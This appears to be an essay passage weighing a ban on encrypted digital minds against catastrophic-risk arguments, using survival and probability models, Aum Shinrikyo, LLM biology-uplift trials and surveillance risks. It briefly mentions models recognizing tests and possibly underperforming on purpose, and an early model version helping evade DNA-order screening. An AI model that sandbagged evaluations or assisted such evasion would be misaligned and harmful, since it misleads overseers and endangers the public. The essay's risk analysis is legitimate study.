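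Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to estimate how long civilizations survive once they have advanced biotechnology. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. His model has two parameters. E is the number of entities (individuals, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. The entities act independently, and civilization ends the first time one of them acts. The probability that it survives for y years is

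C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

Half of all such civilizations end within about 0.7/(E × P) years, and their average lifetime is always less than 1/(E × P) years.

E counts only people who can obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Many people could find out how a nuclear bomb works, but Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. P covers every reason somebody might act, including hatred, mental illness, gullibility and badly designed equipment.

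To see how far biotechnology might raise E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. These listed about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With E at 10,000 and P at one in ten million, a civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years, and it would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten years.

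He also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer patients. P would then have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk under 1 per cent, which he suspects is impossible "given human nature". Even if P were exactly one in a billion, only one civilization in 10^24 would survive for about 56,000 years.

Such a long projection assumes that E and P stay constant, and Sotos admits that in a real civilization they probably would not. E falls, for example, when people start using a defence. He replies that biology may allow a long series of different attacks, each of which needs its own defence. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2020), which cites his work, finds no explicit evidence that intelligent life eventually destroys itself and leaves the probability of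 self-destruction open, including the possibility that it is zero.

Population growth shortens a civilization's median lifetime. Sotos calculates that if E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Digital minds could multiply much faster. If E doubled every year, his formula would reduce the 600 years to less than nine.

The results also depend on how the end of civilization is defined. Sotos generalized an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population. On average, humanity took 8,000 years to fall below 4,000 people, which Cooper counted as extinction. But at those rates there would be about three attacks a day at first, so billions of people would probably die in the first week. Humanity must therefore be a small remnant for nearly all of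 the 8,000 years, and by Bostrom's definition the devastation comes almost at once.

Sotos notes that machine intelligences could count towards E. An encrypted mind would count only if it could get its weapon built and released. A world with a trillion encrypted minds might therefore have an E of a trillion, a thousand or zero.

### When one attack is not enough

In Bostrom's easy-nukes story no single bomber ends civilization, and hundreds of people each have to destroy a city. Suppose that devastation takes k separate successful attacks, and write m for the expected number of successes, N × p. When each mind's chance is small, the probability of at least k successes is very nearly

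1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

| Expected successes (m) | One attack is enough | Five attacks needed | A hundred attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | less than 0.00001% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56% | almost 0 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | almost 0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 51% |

When devastation takes many successful attacks, the danger depends on whether m, the expected number of successes, passes a threshold. If it takes a hundred, the risk is less than one in a billion when m is 50 and almost 100 per cent when m is 150. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that even Type-1 vulnerabilities probably require some minimum number of actors, who also have to coordinate. Coordination would make an attack harder than the table suggests, because the attackers would also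 have to find one another.

In practice, nobody knows k for an invention that does not exist yet. That ignorance lies behind Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but the calculation for a residual of 8,000 people works for one of any size R. If the possible numbers of attackers, from one to R, span D orders of magnitude, halving the residual cuts the risk by 0.301/D, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Bostrom's 5 per cent therefore matches a residual of a million people (D = 6), and his 10 per cent matches a residual of a thousand (D = 3). The same reasoning gives the effect of larger reductions:

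| Share of the residual removed | Fall in risk if R is 1,000 | Fall in risk if R is 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |

Supporters of the ban can use this result to argue against milder remedies, but it also counts against an imperfect ban. A ban that stopped nine in ten hidden designers would remove only a sixth to a third of the risk they pose.

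The small percentages depend on the assumption about orders of magnitude. If every whole number of attackers from one to R were equally likely, halving the residual would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption is reasonable for someone who has no idea how destructive the next black ball will be, since it gives a technology that kills a million people per attacker about the same chance as one that kills a billion. It is less reasonable for the weapon supporters of the ban usually have in mind, a pathogen that needs a single release. Then k is one, and the value of a partial remedy depends on the expected number of successes.

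### A billion copies of a thousand people

All these formulas assume that the actors are independent. That may be roughly true of strangers, but it is doubtful for digital minds that are copies of one another. Suppose a billion encrypted minds consist of a million copies each of 1,000 original people, and that one person in a million is a destroyer who would certainly succeed.

If each copy's character were drawn independently, we would expect 1,000 destroyers among the billion, and catastrophe would be practically certain. If every copy keeps the character of its original, a catastrophe happens only if at least one of the 1,000 originals was a destroyer, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent. The expected number of destroyers is 1,000 in both cases, but when copies share a character, there are about a million destroyers in one world out of a thousand and none in the rest.

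Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because their experiences would differ after copying. An attacker might deceive or torture one of them, or a fault might damage its reasoning. If each of the billion copies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a destroyer in this way, we would expect one destroyer, and the risk would return to about 63 per cent. If the chance were one in a trillion, such changes would add only another 0.1 per cent. So a billion copies behave like a thousand actors only if copies hardly ever turn destructive independently of one another.

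Copying also weakens the protection that comes from needing many attackers. A thousand unrelated people would almost never include a hundred who want to destroy the world, but a single digital mind with that wish and a million copies could supply them immediately. Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that the members of a group would usually all have to share the wish, because few ideologies could bring that about. But copies of one such mind would already share it.

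A government could use this dependence without reading anybody's thoughts. It could assess 1,000 people before letting them make copies and limit how many copies each person makes. Assessing 1,000 people is a far smaller task than inspecting a billion minds. These measures would do nothing about copies that changed later, so their value depends on how often copies change.

Even minds that are not copies are all subject to the same laws of nature. Suppose that p is equally likely to be zero, because no such weapon is possible, or two in a million. The average is one in a million, but the risk from a million minds is 43 per cent, not the 63 per cent it would be if p were known to be one in a million. The risk can never exceed 50 per cent, however many minds there are, because there is a 50 per cent chance that no such weapon is possible. In a large enough population, the chance of catastrophe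 is close to the chance that such a weapon is possible and within a hidden designer's reach, so adding another trillion minds hardly changes it.

### How many people would do it

Estimates of the apocalyptic residual depend on what counts as belonging to it. *who shapes global risk* describes a test that the writer Torres proposed, in which an apocalyptic agent is anyone who would press a button that instantly killed all humans. This excludes most terrorists, since rebels who want to free their people have no reason to kill them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists several kinds of people who might become a danger as powerful weapons spread:

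- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must end in order to be saved
- future ecoterrorists, who see human extinction as the way to save the biosphere
- negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about reducing suffering and might conclude that nobody should be left to suffer
- lone killers, school shooters for example, whose only aim is to take as many others with them as they can.

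Kallenborn and Ackerman find real examples of most of these motives. Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off an apocalyptic war and released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. A 1989 article in the Earth First! Journal called for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans. An environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few of its own revolutionaries. But Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism.

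Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude from the variety of human beliefs and the size of the population that at least a handful of people would almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight people, that is one in a billion. Bostrom's tentative figure of more than one in a million gives at least 8,000 people, a thousand or more times as many. Neither estimate comes from a count. They differ partly because Bostrom's figure covers people who would destroy a city, while Kallenborn and Ackerman's covers people who want to exterminate humanity.

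Critics who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that people with the relevant skills almost never use them to kill. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of scientists from more than 30 Swiss academic institutes. Most rated the risk of biological material being misused as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats, and only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Participants noted that many of the tools had been available for years, yet the only large-scale misuse of research had been the anthrax letters of 2001. Kallenborn and Ackerman also judge terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, mainly because their abilities have fallen so far short of their ambitions.

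Suppose, for illustration, that the 180,000 experienced authors in Sotos's search had each worked for twenty years, or 3.6 million person-years in total, and that none of them ever tried to end civilization. If one such person in 1.2 million made an attempt each year, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only 5 per cent. The record would therefore be strong evidence against any higher rate, but it would be compatible with both Sotos's one in ten million and zero. The limit for a trillion minds is 10^-16 per mind per year, about eight billion times lower than the rate this record could exclude.

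The record may understate how many people want a catastrophe, since a biologist who wished for one but knew no way to cause it would leave no trace. It may also overstate the danger, because wanting to press a button is very different from working for years on a pathogen, and somebody in despair may recover before the work is finished. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant that millions of people would die, but they do not report that he ever tried to build such a device. Encryption does not change anybody's wish to destroy, but fast thinking might shorten the years of work during which a destroyer could lose interest.

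### What a ban would have to achieve

A supporter of the ban can respond to this uncertainty by aiming for near-perfect enforcement. Bostrom sets that standard for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, saying that every state would have to prevent malicious use with "virtually perfect reliability". If we expect 10,000 successes without a ban and want to cut the risk of even one to about 1 per cent, the ban must reduce the expected number to 0.01. It can therefore miss only one hidden designer in a million.

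| Expected successes without a ban | Risk without a ban | Risk if the ban misses 1 in 100 | Risk if the ban misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

A ban that misses one designer in a hundred makes a great difference if we expect between about 0.1 and 100 successes without it. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and far above it the ban fails anyway. Supporters who stress the vast number of future digital minds may therefore weaken their own case, because an imperfect ban can do less as the expected number of successes grows. Sotos writes that it is unknown whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero.

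Most digital people who want privacy would presumably obey a ban, but a destroyer would have the strongest reason to hide, so destroyers would be overrepresented among those who defied it. Suppose that a billion encrypted minds include 10,000 who would succeed in causing a catastrophe. A ban persuades or forces 99.9 per cent of all the minds to become readable, but one in ten of the destroyers escapes it. One million encrypted minds are left, and 1,000 of them are destroyers. The share of destroyers has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, so the average remaining mind is a hundred times more likely to be one. Sotos mentions the extreme case of somebody who acquires a civilization-ending skill in order to use it. P for that person is 1, however low the average is for everyone else.

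A supporter could reply that the ban also makes the police's work easier. They have a million machines to find instead of a billion, and they don't need to know what a mind was thinking, because running an encrypted mind is already an offence. Inspectors could also notice if a law-abiding mind became dangerous after giving up encryption. These are real advantages, but a search thorough enough to miss only one destroyer in a million would probably raise many false alarms.

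The ban might also increase the number of destroyers. Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual does not have a fixed membership, and that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance makes more people hate the world, and the threat they pose justifies still more surveillance. His main illustration is fictional, and although he cites studies of totalitarian societies, he does not estimate the size of the effect. It would have to be large to cancel the benefit of an effective ban. If the ban stopped nine destroyers in ten but doubled the number of people who wanted to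 destroy, a fifth of the original danger would remain instead of a tenth.

Finally, a ban on encrypted minds can reduce only the risk that comes from encrypted minds. Human designers and programs without experiences could also design such a weapon. If their expected number of successes were one, even a perfect ban on encrypted minds would leave a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

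## Whether a design made in private is enough to cause a catastrophe

In the calculations about numbers of designers, p covered everything that has to go right for a destroyer, from wanting to destroy civilization to carrying out the attack. Encryption hides only part of that. Before a weapon designed in a virtual home can hurt anyone, somebody usually has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it in the physical world, where other people may notice. The evidence about these steps comes from terrorists, students and AI models, so applying it to encrypted minds is an extrapolation.

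| Stage | Can it happen wholly inside a computation? | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | Only the size of the computation |
| Testing | As far as the designer can trust a simulation | Experiments, accidents, illness |
| Materials | No | Orders, thefts, odd purchases |
| Practical skill | Study, but no practice with real materials | Recruitment, training, failed attempts |
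| Production | Only if the weapon is software | Buildings, equipment, waste |
| Release | Only if the weapon travels over a network | The attack and the preparations for it |

Suppose a destroyer has a probability d of getting a working design and a probability r of completing every later stage with it. Its probability of success, p, is then d × r. Hidden computation can raise d to at most 1, so its help with the design can multiply p by at most 1/d. If half of all destroyers could get a design anyway, that help would at most double p. If only one in a thousand could, it might raise p a thousandfold. But p can never exceed r, however good the design. The case for a ban is therefore strong when a weapon is hard to design and easy to make, and weak in the opposite case.

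### A simple bomb without the material

Nuclear weapons are hard to make even for people who know how to design them. Nielsen writes in his notes on Bostrom's paper that Ted Taylor, America's leading designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb, with an unpredictable yield, which was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out such a design. Neither man could have built a bomb with that knowledge alone, because a bomb needs fissile material. Nobody knows an easy way to make this material, and an international treaty controls its distribution. Bostrom notes that more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons, and that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

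An encrypted mind that repeated Zimmerman's work would add almost nothing to the danger. A supporter of the ban could answer that the mind might look for an easier way to get the material. Nielsen calculates that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars, so the cost of energy does not explain why nuclear weapons are so expensive. There may be a cheap process nobody has thought of, as in the easy-nukes story.

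But a simulation only works out the consequences of the laws and measurements it is given. If the cheap process depends on something nobody has measured, the designer needs to run an experiment with equipment outside the computation. Theory can also mislead well-informed people. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

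### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo attempted every stage of a biological weapons program. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and roughly two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reports on a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect. Bleek, who worked on the early part of the project, summarizes the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

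The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had studied virology at doctoral level, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. In 1990 members of the sect sprayed large volumes of what they hoped was a toxin near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but had no symptoms of poisoning. In 1993 the sect tried a different agent, which also seems to have harmed no people.

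Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained a harmful strain. If it had, he adds, its members would probably have struggled to grow the organism, then almost certainly exposed themselves to it, and then spread it too badly to make many other people ill. A better design would not have solved any of those problems. Danzig gave a similar explanation, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), for why the same sect managed to kill people with sarin. He said that growing bacteria takes a feel acquired in a laboratory, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A good design is therefore more useful to a chemical attacker, but a chemical does not spread between victims as an infection does, so killing 15 per cent of humanity would take an enormous quantity.

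Outsiders also noticed signs of the sect's work. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of its buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Inspectors could have uncovered the programme about two years earlier by following up the complaints, without reading anybody's thoughts.

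One failure is limited evidence, though. Bleek attributes it as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more competent. He also notes that the sect kept trying after each failure. If five stages each had a 50 per cent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be nearly one half. That calculation treats attempts as independent, so it overstates the chances of a group that lacks the same skill every time. Repeated physical attempts also give the police more chances to notice, while a mind can discard a thousand designs in private without leaving a trace.

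### Novices with a laboratory and a language model

An encrypted mind that couldn't do laboratory work itself might still coach somebody who could. As a rough comparison, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Those questions didn't test whether such a system could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

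*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

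Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they succeeded about six days sooner on the task that involved growing cells. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that language models made success less likely, to 2.62.

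Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It does suggest that much work remains after the design stage. Even with the genetic sequences they needed, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks. Those who succeeded had completed separate exercises, some of them simplified, rather than a whole project.

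A supporter of the ban could find the same numbers alarming. Nine of the 153 beginners finished after eight weeks of part-time work without a teacher. If a thousand people who wanted to destroy civilization did as well, about sixty would get that far. They would still have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, and produce and release something dangerous, none of which Hong and colleagues tested.

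The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that newer systems could do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a research institute, later examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle, though better advice would help little if beginners failed for lack of hands-on practice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, on tasks that need only a computer, beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with the internet alone. That is a much larger benefit than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

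Greater skill would not raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. We should expect this if skill is one obstacle among several.

### What developers reported about biology in 2026

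Evidence about newer models comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its model Mythos 5 at the lower level, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later that year it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. An outside review by MCNAIR pointed out how much such judgements depend on labour-intensive tests with people.

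OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI rated both High for biology and chemistry, which is below its Critical level, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One of the tests comes close to measuring whether a hidden designer could think of a new weapon. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), two leading experts in pandemic science tested a version of Astra without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those a novice searching for dangerous ideas might write. They concluded that the model had trouble combining known biological concepts into creative or novel threats. SecureBio's independent testing had a similar result. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds no distinct step change in biology.

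These tests may understate what the models can do. Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did, and thezvi worries that models may deliberately underperform. A determined adversary with a year to spend might also get more out of the models than two experts using minimal prompts.

Anthropic gave the lower rating because it sees rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new weapons, and this reason strengthens the case for the ban. If Anthropic is right, d is small for new biological weapons, and hidden minds could raise it a great deal. An uploaded virologist would have the missing talent, and a thousand fast copies of her would provide more of it than any terrorist group has ever been able to recruit.

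### Ways around the laboratory

Designers do not always need to test a weapon. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete weapon of that type, because its physicists trusted their calculations. Biology is harder to calculate, but in 2026 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses do not infect humans. The scientists had to make the viruses to learn which designs worked.

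OpenAI likewise observes that most advances in biology, unlike those in mathematics, depend on laboratory experiments. When it worked with the company Red Queen Bio to improve a laboratory procedure, GPT-5 made progress by proposing changes and learning from several rounds of real results. A hidden designer who wanted to know how a new disease would spread would need a model of human bodies and habits, and could check that model only against people. Some destroyers would release an untested weapon anyway, accepting a lower r, and many of them would fail.

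Automated laboratories could replace people in doing the physical work. Turner also quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research, in which Astra had to carry out a simulated project lasting several weeks. The model designed the experiments, operated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data without human guidance after it started. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be alarming. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few people could set up unnoticed.

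An automated laboratory could fill an encrypted mind's orders by post, so skill might stop being an obstacle for anyone able to pay. But the laboratory would have a building, an owner, suppliers and records. A state could inspect it, require it to identify its customers and check what it makes for them, all without reading a customer's mind. Bostrom similarly proposes having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. In 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such checks have to withstand attempts to evade them. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra, with some of its filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading such screening, and OpenAI corrected this before release.

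The designer can also send the finished design to somebody else. An accomplice may not know what the work is for. Bleek reports that ordinary members of Aum Shinrikyo staffed its weapons plants, often probably without knowing they were making weapons. But a small team that receives a perfect design still needs materials and skill, so the police have the same chances to notice that team as they would any other.

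Publishing the design to everybody is more dangerous than giving it to one accomplice. Suppose that 10,000 destroyers exist and that each, given the design, has one chance in 10,000 of completing the remaining stages. One accomplice would almost certainly fail, but if all of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Publication also alerts the authorities, who can restrict materials at once, and scientists, who can begin work on a defence. But a design that needs only materials already in every home would leave them very little time, as in the easy-nukes story.

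Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could see what the scientists were doing because they were using its service. No provider would see what a digital person did with a similar model run inside a secure home.

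### Attacks that need no physical stage

Malicious software requires none of the physical stages. A designer can write it, test it on a copy of the target program, and release it by sending a message. An encrypted mind with computers in its home could do all of this in complete privacy except sending the message, which takes seconds.

AI models have become much better at this kind of work within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity but not Critical, because they could find flaws and parts of an attack but not assemble a whole one. In November it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code. Astra made the target run instructions of the attacker's choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared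 with 31.5 per cent for its predecessor, released two months earlier. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the fifteen hardest challenges remained unsolved.

A cyberattack would have to be extraordinary to devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense, through deaths or a long economic collapse, because people can repair software and restore machines from copies. An attack might come closer if it stopped electricity, water and food distribution long enough for many people to die. Nobody has shown that this is possible worldwide, and countries use different equipment, some of which can be run by hand. A smaller attack could still help produce a physical weapon, for example by taking control of an automated laboratory and falsifying its records.

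The designer might also create a dangerous AI system and send it out to act on other people's computers. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for the ability to help improve AI, the first of its public models to get that rating. Limiting hidden computing power would make it harder to train a powerful system in secret, but it would protect less if a small program could gather the computing power it needed elsewhere after its release.

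### Where the act would show

A wholly hidden designer could cause a catastrophe alone only if software can do the damage, either directly or through machines it controls. Examples include attacks on computer networks and the release of a dangerous AI system. For nuclear weapons, the first outside sign would be an attempt to get fissile material. For a pathogen, it would be an order, a laboratory or a person who had received the design. The time between that sign and a pathogen attack would depend on how much of the work machines could do.

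The case for a ban is strongest where this interval is shortest. Suppose a digital expert designs a pathogen that an automated laboratory can make from ordinary supplies in a few days. Police who waited for suspicious behaviour would be too late, but a laboratory that checked every order might stop it. Such a weapon would justify reading digital minds only if it could also get past every check on laboratories and suppliers. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours noticed the smell, but nobody would smell a well-run automated plant, so these checks would have to be routine rather than prompted by complaints.

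A software attack gives the least warning. In Christiano's design, every message from a secure home passes through the operator's machine, the only place where anyone could intervene before an attack reaches its target. The operator can delay messages, limit their size or cut the home off without learning what its occupant is thinking. But it cannot tell an attack from a letter if the message is encrypted, so a state that feared software more than pathogens might have to restrict what encrypted minds may send and to whom, and leave the defence of other computers to their owners.

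## Whether the overseer is more dangerous than the hidden designer

A state can pause encrypted minds or limit what they send without reading them. If it banned them entirely, it could also read every digital mind whenever it chose, and critics think this power would be more dangerous than anything a hidden designer is likely to produce. The general worry about surveillance and world government has been published, partly in Bostrom's own paper, but its extension to reading minds is mostly a reconstruction.

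### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom concedes much of the critics' case. He accepts that stronger social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that close surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its will on people whom anonymity now protects. Even a surveillance system that states built in advance and left mostly unused would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could start using it in full.

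He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. The officials strictly obey the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful in the hands of people who acted from malice or, without any wicked motive, from panic or misguided confidence in their own judgement of the public good.

If digital minds had to be readable, the government would always have the ability to read them. A warrant requirement protects a digital person only while the government obeys it, whereas encryption would also protect them from a government that did not. Governments also sometimes lose control of dangerous things. Bostrom mentions in a note that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases".

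He lists other ways a well-intentioned system could go wrong. Someone might subvert it while engineers are still building it, or a flaw might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build their own without its democratic safeguards.

### A government that nobody can replace

Bostrom warns that a global authority strong enough to make reluctant states comply could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, the regime might never let anyone try an alternative and show that it was better.

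The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger before Bostrom wrote his paper. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008; extracts on Econlib, 2005), a chapter of a book that Bostrom co-edited, he considers whether a totalitarian regime could rule the whole world and last. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

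Caplan argues that succession is the weak point of a regime that wants to last. It needs leaders who will not loosen its control after the founder dies, but as long as free countries exist, it must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

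A worldwide power to read minds would make both dangers more likely. A ruler could examine the thoughts of possible successors before choosing one, and keep checking afterwards. A digital ruler need not age, and could hand power to a copy. A ban that covered every country would also leave dissidents with no country to flee to.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, is more sceptical. To become stable, a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close. But a global inspection system would already have achieved some of this before any tyrant took it over.

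In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more at 5 per cent, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly over the period, that is about one chance in 20,000 a year. He worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become the rationale for world government, and thought unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. But he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and said that a reader who feared for the future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

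Caplan argues from history that people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while some that waged total war on it suffered famines. But a government can change its poverty policy after a bad decade, whereas it might not get a second chance after the release of a pathogen that kills billions, so the lesson applies best to dangers that give some warning.

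### Extreme cases on both sides

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a 2018 version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom had said he would write almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance, partly because they were already well known. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for new and unappreciated benefits of governance should also look for new and unappreciated harms. The published paper does discuss several harms, but they are mostly familiar.

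Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios support more governance and others support less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' poor response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology. He would prefer to improve governance, so that societies can get more of its benefits without the harms.

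He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because nobody has shown him data with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than somebody could have two thousand years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg compared weapons using a lethality index and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. A commenter replied that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to develop.

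These observations count against the idea that the world is steadily growing more vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of a sudden discovery, which would not show up in the data until someone made it. They support Hanson's complaint that we have little basis for comparing imagined catastrophes, and his complaint applies equally to an imagined tyranny.

### Repression that makes new enemies

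Ćirković argues in a paper on the PhilSci Archive that repression could also add to the apocalyptic residual through the Ye Wenjie effect. He writes that some people under totalitarian regimes embrace the ideology's nihilism, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", while others become so disappointed with the world that they lose empathy and come to hate humanity. Both followers and victims of a regime could therefore join the apocalyptic residual.

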